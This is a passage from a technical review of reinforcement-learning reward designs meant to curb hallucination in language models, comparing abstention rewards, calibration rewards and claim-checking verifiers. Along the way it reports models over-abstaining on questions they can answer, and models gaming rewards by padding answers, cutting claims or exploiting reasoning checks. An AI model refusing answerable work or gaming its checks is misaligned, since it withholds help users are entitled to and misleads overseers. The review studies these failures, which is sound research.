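Abstaining therefore earns more whenever *p* is below *u*/(1 − *u*).

| Share of unanswerable problems | Abstaining pays if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1 |

A model that can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones should abstain on every problem when half are unanswerable, unless it is certain to solve the answerable ones. The trained models clearly could tell them apart to some extent, since Qwen2.5-7B still solved many answerable problems after training on that mix.

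The same arithmetic applies to a single problem if *u* is the chance, given what the model can detect, that the problem is unanswerable. If that chance is 20%, and the model would solve the problem 20% of the time when it is answerable, attempting it gives an average reward of 0.16, while abstaining gives 0.20. A model trained with this reward can therefore learn to abstain on an answerable problem that is difficult and shows slight signs of being unanswerable. This could explain some of the lost accuracy on AMC23, but the paper doesn't report how often the models abstained on answerable problems.

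If the model can tell that a question has an answer, *u* is 0, and any guess with a chance of being right still has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The reward therefore does not directly discourage the model from guessing at facts it doesn't know, such as a stranger's birthday.

### The missing test on factual questions

The rise in abstention on SelfAware is impressive because the training contained only mathematics. Shi and colleagues take it as evidence that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But they scored only SelfAware's unanswerable questions. Their five answerable tests are all about mathematics, and the appendix adds no answerable factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99% on SelfAware, but a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%.

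Over-abstention of this kind does happen with R-Tuning, a supervised fine-tuning method that *TruthRL* includes as a comparison. The researchers had the model attempt each training question 256 times. If it never got the question right, they trained it to reply "I don't know". After this training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K's school math problems and got only 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% for the original model. This shows that abstention learned in one subject can spread to answerable questions in another. It doesn't show that the models Shi and colleagues trained have the same problem, because R-Tuning doesn't use a reward.

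### Penalizing wrong answers

A developer can discourage guessing on answerable questions by penalizing wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*c*. This uses the scoring rule that Wei and colleagues described for SimpleQA as a training reward. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when *p*, the model's chance of being right, is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* is 1.

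In the earlier GRPO example, a group of eight responses had one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, and the outcome reward discouraged abstaining. With *c* at 1, the same group has an average reward of −0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71.

| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1 | +2.12 | +2.12 |
| Wrong | 5 | −1 | −0.71 | −3.54 |
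| Abstained | 2 | 0 | +0.71 | +1.41 |

Training now makes abstaining more likely on this question. If the group had more correct answers than wrong ones, the average reward would be above 0 and abstentions would get a negative advantage, so the reward discourages abstention on questions the model usually gets right. The reward also works when no response is correct. The model would learn nothing from six wrong answers and two abstentions under an outcome reward, but under this reward the abstentions get a positive advantage.

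### Right and wrong answers in TruthRL

TruthRL uses this three-valued reward with *c* set to 1. The researchers trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 retrieved web pages each. They also trained versions with a two-valued reward that scores wrong answers and abstentions the same. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents.

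The table gives the average results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as percentages of all questions. The abstention rates are calculated from the other figures.

| Training | Without documents: right / wrong / abstained | With documents: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0 | 41.1 / 58.9 / 0 |
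| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

Training with the two-valued reward tests the incentive argument on answerable factual questions, which the hallucination tax experiment left out. Without documents, Llama stopped abstaining altogether and gave 4.6 more right answers and 10.2 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave 5.9 more right answers and 9.2 more wrong ones. These results are good evidence that an outcome reward can increase factual hallucination when a model trains on factual questions, but they don't show that training on mathematics has the same effect.

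The same reward doesn't always increase errors. With documents, it cut Llama's wrong answers by 6.4 points because the model became much better at finding the right answers. Qwen also answered more questions correctly with documents, but its wrong answers still rose by 3.6 points.

Replacing the two-valued reward with the three-valued one lowered Llama's rate of wrong answers with documents from 47.7% to 18.8%, a relative drop of 61%. The rate of right answers also fell, by 7.8 percentage points. If the two versions were otherwise equally capable, about a fifth of the additional abstentions replaced right answers. Some loss of this kind is expected, because abstaining earns a higher expected reward than answering whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%.

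The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining, keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the reward for abstaining is *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when *p*, the probability of being correct, is above (1 + *a*)/2. The results below are for Llama on CRAG. The share of correct answers is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
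|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The paper calls an abstention reward of 0 the best balance because the model trained with it scores highest when errors count as −1 and abstentions as 0. But that model was trained on the same scale. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 removed 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 right ones per 100 questions. That trade might be worthwhile in medicine, but not where errors do little harm.

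### When the model stops answering

Rewarding abstention can also produce a model that hardly ever answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on medical multiple-choice questions. Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct never abstained when the reward was −0.5 and abstained on every question when it was +0.3. With the same reward of +0.3, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct abstained on 41.0% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. On open-ended questions, the approach did not reduce hallucination because the models rarely said "I don't know" during training, which left few abstentions to reward.

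Poor grading can cause the same collapse. When TruthRL replaced its judge model with a rule-based check, the trained model gave wrong answers to only 3.6% of CRAG questions. But judging by its reported score, it gave no right answers and abstained on the other 96.4%. A rule-based check can reject a right answer because of its wording, so training rewards attempts to answer less than it should.

*KARL* (2026) reports that fixed three-valued rewards can cause too much abstention early in training. When no response in a group is correct, abstentions earn the highest reward, so training reinforces them. Once every response is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and learning stops. The model may then keep abstaining on some questions it could have learned to answer.

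A model can even stop answering questions it already gets right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trace this to how a model learns to choose between answering and abstaining. Suppose a model attempts a question with probability *a*, which depends on an internal score. A small change in the score changes *a* in proportion to

*a* × (1 − *a*)

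This factor is 0.25 when the model attempts half the questions and about 0.001 when it attempts one in a thousand. When the model rarely answers, the factor weakens both the reward and the KL penalty, a common addition to the reward that is meant to keep a model close to its starting version. Neither then does much to make the model start answering again.

The model starts abstaining on hard questions because attempting them loses points. This spreads to easy questions if the model uses some of the same internal mechanisms to decide whether to answer both kinds.

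Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. They measured the model's probability of attempting each of 500 other easy questions. The median probability fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94–97% of these questions right. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions as a control, the median stayed at 1.000.

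A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast. The model started answering again after more than 6,000 steps, but its average probability of attempting the easy questions recovered only to 0.65.

These are clear cases of over-abstention, and the control shows that the hard questions caused it in the smaller model. But the researchers designed the mixture to meet the conditions for a collapse. They also made the model decide with its first token whether to answer or refuse, so the result may not carry over to models that refuse in their own words.

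TruthRL's models may have avoided this collapse because answering didn't lose points on average during training. Before training, when given the documents, Llama answered 48.8% of CRAG questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly, which would earn a positive average reward. Che and colleagues suggest that training with retrieved documents may not meet the conditions for a collapse.

### A penalty that disappears

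Che and colleagues also found that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty size a developer chooses. If seven of eight responses in a group abstain and one is wrong, the wrong answer receives a reward of −*c*. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which grows in proportion to *c*, so the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether *c* is 1 or 100. If the one attempt is correct, its advantage is +2.65.

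The two advantages balance when the model is right half the time. So once a model rarely answers, training pushes it to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer set *c* to 4.5 to get a threshold of 82%. This doesn't affect TruthRL, whose penalty of 1 already implies a threshold of 50%, but it would matter to a developer who wanted a more cautious medical model. Dropping the division by the standard deviation avoids this problem, but Che and colleagues find that a model can still collapse into abstaining even then.

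### Rewards that change with the question

Other researchers vary the reward for abstaining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for search agents, models that look up information before answering. It estimates the model's chance *p* of answering each question correctly and bases the reward for abstaining on 1 − *p*. An attempt receives a reward of *p* on average, so answering has the higher expected reward when *p* is above one half. The method also moves the reward for abstaining towards −1 if the agent abstains far too often across a batch of questions, and towards +1 if it abstains far too rarely.

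*TIAR* (2026) instead adjusts the advantage that GRPO gives to an abstention according to the question's difficulty. It contrasts this with a 2026 method by Wu and colleagues, in which the user sets a risk level *t* between 0 and 1 and the reward for abstaining is 2*t* − 1. If the rewards for right and wrong answers are +1 and −1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining exactly when *p*, the model's chance of being right, is above *t*. With *t* set to 0.9, the model should answer only when that chance is above 90%. If one model learned to follow the setting, it could in principle serve both cautious and less cautious users.

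### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also have the model answer every question and say how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way with the following reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which penalizes both confident errors and unwarranted doubt.

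| | 90% confidence | 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.01 |

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states a confidence of exactly *p*. The average penalty is then *p*(1 − *p*), which leaves a reward of

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

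Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would lose 0.25 points on average. Adding a reward of 1 for correct answers fixes this for the Brier score, but not for every measure of calibration. Under the logarithmic score, another common choice, the honest answer would still average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while the deliberately wrong answer would score 0.

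Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table also shows average results on six other tests, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

| Reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: ECE |
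|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, and accuracy was less than one point lower than with the outcome reward. On the other tests, it halved the untrained model's calibration error to 0.21, which is still high.

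On HotpotQA, ordinary reinforcement learning with an outcome reward lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.53 to 0.37. The paper's claim that such training hurts calibration held only on the other tests. The remaining ECE on HotpotQA equals the model's rate of wrong answers, as it would if the model claimed to be nearly certain of every answer.

The confidence reward improved calibration more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty did. Telling the outcome-trained model to analyze what might be wrong with its answer lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing such an analysis.

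A second experiment used 15,000 math problems. With an outcome reward, average accuracy on five tests from other subjects rose from 47.8% to 52.5%, while ECE worsened slightly from 0.45 to 0.49. With the confidence reward, accuracy was 50.9% and ECE was 0.25. Reinforcement learning on math without a cold start therefore didn't lower average accuracy on other subjects in this experiment, whereas DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA. The five tests include science and common-sense questions, so factual recall may not have improved. Damani and colleagues also asked the model again whenever they couldn't find an answer in its reply, so unfinished reasoning would have lowered its score less.

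### From confidence to abstention

A model trained this way still answers every question, and the TruthRL paper points out that even perfect calibration wouldn't stop it from giving wrong answers. To reduce them, the developer has to withhold answers below some confidence threshold. The developer can choose that threshold after training and set it higher for medical questions than for trivia, whereas a fixed penalty builds one threshold into the model.

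Withholding low-confidence answers works well only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Damani and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tests, so if you paired a right answer with a wrong one, the wrong one would have higher confidence in nearly a third of such pairs. Withholding would therefore remove many errors but also many right answers. The paper doesn't measure this trade-off directly.

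Che and colleagues tested a version with a threshold, using the same kind of question mixture that had made their other models stop answering. They gave correctness twice the weight of the confidence term. With equal weights, the average reward is *p*², where *p* is the model's chance of success. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.1 on a hard question then adds only 0.01, which provides little incentive to improve.

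With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't collapse. The share of questions it answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98%, with 94% accuracy. But the researchers measured confidence by probing the models' internal activity, and they haven't shown that the same threshold would work on the confidence a model states in words.

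## Rewarding factual accuracy within the reasoning

A reward for abstaining or for accurate confidence is still based only on the final answer, so a model can get the full reward for a correct answer that it reached through false claims. Several research groups have tried checking the claims in the reasoning as well. This might also improve the answers, because Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning chains with a false fact led to correct answers less often.

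### How FSPO scores a response

Li and Ng call their method Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). The model sees only a question and writes out its reasoning and an answer. FSPO splits the reasoning into sentences, and a verifier (a separate model, HHEM-2.1) compares each one with Wikipedia passages that come with the question. A sentence scores +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. Phrases such as "Wait" score 0. The reward for the whole response is

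reward = answer score + average sentence score

The answer score is the usual outcome reward of 1 or 0, so the total runs from −1 to 2.

FSPO also changes the advantage, which ordinary GRPO keeps the same for every token in a response. FSPO reverses the advantage's sign for sentences scored as contradicted in above-average responses and for sentences scored as supported in below-average ones.

Suppose a group has only two responses. Response A has the correct answer and four sentences scoring +1, +1, 0 and −1. Its reward is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Response B has a wrong answer and sentences scoring +1, +1, 0 and 0, so its reward is 0.5. GRPO's formula gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, and FSPO then adjusts these advantages sentence by sentence.

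| Sentence | Advantage in response A | Advantage in response B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | +1 | +1 |
| Neither supported nor contradicted | +1 | −1 |
| Contradicted | −1 | −1 |

Training therefore makes supported sentences more likely and contradicted sentences less likely, whether or not the reasoning leads to a correct answer.

As a side effect, the rule can reward a supported sentence more in a bad response than in a good one. If one response in a group of eight is much worse than the rest, its advantage can be −2.65 while the others get +0.38. A supported sentence in the worst response then gets +2.65, about seven times what it would get in one of the others.

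FSPO also keeps most of the incentive to guess. A plain "I don't know" scores 0 because it contains no correct answer and no claim to check. The expected reward for an attempt is the model's chance of being right plus the average sentence score. Abstaining is therefore better only if the attempt would contain enough contradicted claims to outweigh that chance.

### What FSPO improved

Li and Ng trained three models, using FSPO on 2,000 multi-step factual questions and ordinary GRPO on about 8,000 math problems. The table shows percentage scores before and after training.

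| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 65.2 → 89.5 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 73.2 → 89.4 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 77.5 → 86.2 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

Every score rose a lot, so a model can get better at math and at resisting false claims in the same training run. The math gains probably come mainly from the math problems, which FSPO didn't change.

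The gains on HaluEval-QA may partly reflect better formatting, since all three models started below the 50% expected from random guessing. Formatting alone could explain the base model's rise to 83.0% only if about 58% of its initial answers were readable and 83% of those were correct. This is possible, but the paper does not report how many answers were readable.

Adding factual questions to the training data improved HaluEval-QA accuracy up to 2,000 questions, but accuracy was mediocre with 4,000 or 8,000. Math accuracy also fell at 8,000.

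To find out what the sentence scores contribute, Li and Ng also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on the same mixture with plain GRPO and an outcome reward. This is the paper's only controlled test of whether outcome rewards cause hallucination. In their discussion, they report that FSPO beat plain GRPO on both HaluEval-QA and MATH-500 throughout training. They don't state there whether plain GRPO finished above or below the starting score of 48.0% on HaluEval-QA, which we need to know to tell whether the outcome reward increased hallucination.

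An unofficial online summary of *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, the published version of the paper, lists 62.0% for plain GRPO. If that's right, the outcome reward improved the score by 14 points, which would be evidence against the claim in the paper's title. But the number doesn't appear in the paper's text, and the summary makes other mistakes, such as listing the base model's HaluEval-QA score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the number needs to be checked against the plotted results. Either way, FSPO's advantage over GRPO shows that checking sentences helps, but it doesn't show that training without the check does harm.

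### Three theorems about outcome rewards

Li and Ng designed FSPO to fix three problems that they derive mathematically. The first is unstable training. They show that the variance of a training update (how much it differs from one attempt to the next) is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is largest when *p* is 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 as *p* does, which contradicts their conclusion that the variance is "extremely high" when *p* is small. The ratio of the variance to the square of the average update, which is (1 − *p*)/*p*, does grow as *p* shrinks.

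| *p* | Variance, *p*(1 − *p*) | Relative to the squared average, (1 − *p*)/*p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 99 |

Li and Ng mention this relative measure in their proof, so their point about rare, large updates still holds. But noisy updates favor correct answers on average, and the theorem doesn't explain why the noise would produce false claims in particular.

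According to the theorem about entropy (how widely a model spreads its probability over different responses), training must keep entropy above some minimum, which raises the risk of hallucination. High entropy follows directly from the proof's assumption that the model has to give every unexplored response at least a small probability. So the theorem describes what a model needs to keep finding new answers, but not how training affects it.

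Li and Ng report no entropy measurements, and the evidence described earlier suggests the opposite. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* warns that training for average reward can concentrate a model's probability on one output, and DeepMath-Zero's repeated answers agreed with each other more often than their accuracy justified.

The remaining theorem is that an outcome reward can't correct a model that is certain of a wrong answer. This explains why existing errors persist, but not why training would create new ones. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that entropy stays high, since a model that is certain of one answer has very low entropy.

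Li and Ng argue that FSPO lets a model escape from this state. That works if the model varies its reasoning, because some versions will contain more supported sentences than others. But if the model writes the same response every time, every advantage is 0. FSPO leaves advantages of 0 unchanged, so the model remains stuck.

The theorems treat each response as either right or wrong, so none of them covers abstention. They also apply equally to mathematics, where the same kind of training greatly improves accuracy. They therefore can't explain why a model would get better at math while hallucinating more about facts.

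### The control runs in KnowRL

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, also check the reasoning against Wikipedia. They break it into separate factual statements and count how many the matching articles support. Leaving aside a bonus or penalty of 1 for formatting, the reward is

- 2 for a correct answer
- −1 + (supported statements ÷ 15, up to a maximum of 1) for any other answer

This is a weak check on the reasoning. The statements affect the reward only if the answer is wrong, so false claims that lead to a correct answer aren't penalized. Even when the answer is wrong, unsupported statements don't reduce the reward. A wrong answer that follows 15 true statements and 15 false ones gets the same reward as one that follows only the same 15 true ones.

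This June 2025 version gives no special reward for refusing, unlike the version that *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tried to reproduce.

KnowRL begins with a cold start on correct answers and long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Ren and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning with different parts of the reward switched off. The table gives the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition math problems.

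| Training | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 34.3 | 16.7 |
| Cold start, then format reward only | 36.8 | 3.7 | 14.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |
| Cold start, then format and correctness | 37.8 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| Cold start, then format and facts | 37.8 | 6.2 | 14.6 | 35.9 | 13.3 |
| Cold start, then all three | 38.2 | 4.6 | 13.9 | 37.4 | 13.3 |

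Most of the improvement appeared even when the reward covered only formatting, so it probably came from the cold start. Adding the fact reward to the correctness reward changed the three hallucination scores by 0.1 to 0.5 points. The GPQA score rose by 4 points, while the drop on AIME 2025 was equivalent to a single problem.

Without a cold start, adding the fact reward lowered scores on TruthfulQA from 34.8 to 33.5 and on SimpleQA from 1.7 to 1.3, and the model solved four fewer AIME problems.

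In these runs, training on factual questions with only the format and correctness rewards barely changed the hallucination scores, with or without a cold start. This is some evidence that an outcome reward does not always make a model less factual.

The measurements are rough, though. KnowRL's SimpleQA figures leave out questions the model refused to answer, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. Its TruthfulQA score measures how closely the wording of an answer matches reference answers, not whether the answer is true.

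### Long answers

A biography or an explanation can contain dozens of claims, and no stored solution covers them all. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used VeriScore, a tool that extracts the claims from a response, searches the web and judges whether the results support each one. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, the share of supported claims was 10 percentage points lower for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 13 points lower for the reasoning model QwQ-32B than for Qwen2.5-32B.

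A reward based only on the share of supported claims has an obvious weakness, because a model can raise it by making fewer claims. The researchers therefore combined three terms:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the response to the original model's)

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total. For a response with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, the first term is 0.73. If the model cuts the response to 10 supported claims, the term rises to 0.91, although the reader loses 20 supported claims along with the 10 unsupported ones. The second term rewards detail, but with λ at 0.1 it only narrows the gap between the two responses from 0.18 to about 0.07, so the short response still scores higher.

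The third term is there because correct details can still be irrelevant. When asked about Leon Wildes, an early version of the model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of this reward. They first used the model's own most accurate responses to teach it to write out factual reasoning. The win rate is how often a judge model chose the trained model's response over the original model's.

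| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Supported share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

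The version with the highest share of supported claims did worst with the judge, because the model had padded its responses with true but less relevant statements. Adding the relevance term to the supported share kept most of the gain in accuracy and made the responses slightly better than the original model's. The paper warns that rewarding accuracy alone leads to shorter, less detailed responses, but in this table the model made more supported claims.

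This shows that reinforcement learning can greatly reduce unsupported claims while a model reasons at length. The researchers didn't test the effect on mathematics. VeriScore provided both the reward and the final measurement, though with different underlying models, and no people checked the results.

### Rewarding only responses without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A verifier checks the whole response against retrieved web pages. The reward is 0 if the pages contradict anything in the response and 1 otherwise.

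An admission of ignorance contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer. With this reward alone, a model could do perfectly by never answering. The researchers prevent this with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Under this combined objective, the best possible model multiplies the original probability of each response by

e^(reward ÷ β)

and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β is the strength of the penalty, which was 0.001 for the larger model. With β that small, wrong answers almost vanish, while correct answers and abstentions keep their original proportions to each other.

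| Question | Before: right / wrong / abstained | Best possible result: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% / 30% / 10% | 86% / 0% / 14% |
| Obscure | 2% / 88% / 10% | 17% / 0% / 83% |

In these made-up examples, the model abstains mostly on the obscure question, even though the reward doesn't distinguish between abstaining and answering correctly. Real training stops far short of this limit. It also can't increase abstention in a model that never abstains before training.

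The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, which already had reasoning training. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", the average rate of wrong answers on two sets of short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When the prompt asked for a best guess instead, the model was still about as accurate as before, so it had not lost the knowledge. (The abstract describes "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on the two sets, but these must be percentage points, because their average matches the 33-point fall.)

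Training with the binary reward cut the share of incorrect claims in long responses by about 39%. The paper gives two starting values, 76.2% in the introduction and 61.9% in the results, so the relative fall is the safer figure. In the introduction, the final share is 45.8%, compared with 51.7% for a model trained with VeriScore as a continuous reward. The VeriScore model's score on a test of general response quality dropped by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the model trained with the binary reward.

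The researchers report no loss in math or coding, but they stopped training if a checkpoint's score fell by more than 10% on any test of general ability, which helped rule out large losses in advance.

They argue that an all-or-nothing reward is harder to game because a change of style can't earn partial credit. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, found less difference between the two kinds of reward. Rewarding the share of supported claims gave slightly better accuracy per claim than an all-or-nothing reward.

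### Whether checking the reasoning adds anything

Wang and colleagues also made the comparison most relevant to FSPO and KnowRL by training models with the same kind of claim check on the final answer alone, on the full reasoning as well, or on a summary of the reasoning that the model wrote afterwards.

Checking the full reasoning helped when the model had a document to work from, but hurt on LongFact, a set of open-ended questions with no document provided. The researchers suspect that the verifier treated tentative ideas as false claims, even when the model later corrected them. They also cite Baker and colleagues, who found that supervising reasoning directly may teach a model to exploit the check.

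They dropped full checking because its inconsistent results didn't justify the resources it required, and they compared the other two versions in detail. The training also included unanswerable math problems and a reward of 0.1 for refusing to answer a short question. In the table, "AIME" means accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

| Model | What the verifier checked | TriviaQA: right / wrong | SimpleQA: right / wrong | AIME |
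|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | No further training | 36.5 / 61.5 | 1.9 / 51.1 | 49.2, 39.2 |
| | Answer only | 43.3 / 26.9 | 1.9 / 12.4 | 66.6, 49.2 |
| | Answer and summary | 45.9 / 27.9 | 2.2 / 14.2 | 65.0, 52.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | No further training | 33.7 / 65.9 | 2.7 / 70.6 | 62.5, 50.0 |
| | Answer only | 41.2 / 18.8 | 0.7 / 5.0 | 55.0, 43.3 |
| | Answer and summary | 45.4 / 28.9 | 1.8 / 13.0 | 62.5, 47.5 |

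Both versions cut wrong answers by more than half. Checking the summary as well added 2.6 right answers and 1 wrong one per 100 TriviaQA questions for MiMo, and 4.2 right answers and 10.1 wrong ones for Qwen3-4B. So Qwen3-4B attempted more questions but was less reliable on the ones it attempted. Qwen3-4B kept more of its math ability when the verifier also checked the summary, while MiMo improved at math either way.

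These results suggest that a model can become much less likely to give false answers even when its reasoning isn't checked. They don't contradict FSPO's gains, because Li and Ng used different models and tests and treated exploratory sentences as neutral. With the rewards mixed together, we also can't tell how much of the reduction in errors came from checking claims and how much from rewarding refusals.

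The learned caution also didn't carry over to prompts without the instruction to say "I don't know." In a separate run, Wang and colleagues included that instruction in only half of the training prompts. When they removed it from all the test prompts, the model didn't abstain on any of the unanswerable questions.

### Shorter answers and faulty checks

Wang and colleagues' trained models also wrote much less, even though the reward penalized uninformative responses. The figures below for Qwen3-4B are the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct. FactScore here is a set of factual questions asked without a reference document, and the model finds it much harder than LongFact.

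| What the verifier checked | LongFact: true / false claims per response | FactScore: true / false claims per response |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 20.3 / 2.3 | 4.8 / 11.8 |
| Answer only | 10.8 / 0.4 | 2.7 / 2.5 |
| Answer and summary | 14.3 / 0.4 | 6.1 / 1.9 |

On LongFact, the version that checked only the answer lost about five true claims for every false one it removed. The ratio was much better on FactScore, where the model made more true claims than before with the summary check.

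Scores for whole responses can hide this loss because a response with no claims counts as free of errors. The share of FactScore responses without an error rose from 5% to 44%, but the trained models refused about 30% of the questions.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep responses informative. When they rewarded responses for making more claims, responses got longer but had the lowest accuracy. When they rewarded responses that a judge found more informative than the original model's, the number of claims didn't increase, possibly because the judge penalized the errors in the original responses.

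Verifier errors can shorten responses too. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, and a response gets no reward if any claim is rejected. A response with 20 true claims would then get no reward about 46% of the time, compared with about 14% for a response with 5. The model could therefore get more reward by making fewer claims, even if all its claims were true.

The choice of verifier matters. Wang and colleagues got worse results with Gemini Flash than with GPT-OSS-120B, which was stricter, but they didn't study the verifier's effect systematically.

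### Claims without evidence

The methods also differ in how they treat a claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

| Method | Effect of a claim the evidence doesn't cover |
|---|---|
| FSPO | Scores 0 |
| KnowRL | Earns nothing and costs nothing |
| VeriScore reward | Lowers the share of supported claims |
| Wang and colleagues | Costs the response its reward for accuracy |
| Binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues | Accepted as if it were true |

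Penalizing every claim that the retrieved pages don't support discourages true claims about obscure subjects, which the pages are less likely to cover. If only contradicted claims are penalized, the model can still invent details that no page mentions. Chen, Asai and colleagues gathered the pages before training by searching for material related to a reference response, so the pages may not cover what the model claims. They also discarded questions with fewer than three pages, and KnowRL dropped questions that it couldn't match to Wikipedia. The models therefore got the least practice on poorly documented subjects, where they are most likely to make things up.

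Other methods try to avoid retrieval during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts in advance, based on what the original model can already state correctly. It rewards the model for covering the checklist, and a separate reward model scores the model's claims for accuracy. The coverage reward makes it harder for the model to score well by saying very little.

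Researchers in 2026 have mostly continued to check individual steps. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) penalize unsupported steps but preserve credit for valid ones in a partly correct solution. They report fewer hallucinations across several models, with answers at least as accurate as before. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies a similar idea to small reasoning models. It criticizes TruthRL, which rewards abstention, for largely ignoring false claims in the reasoning.

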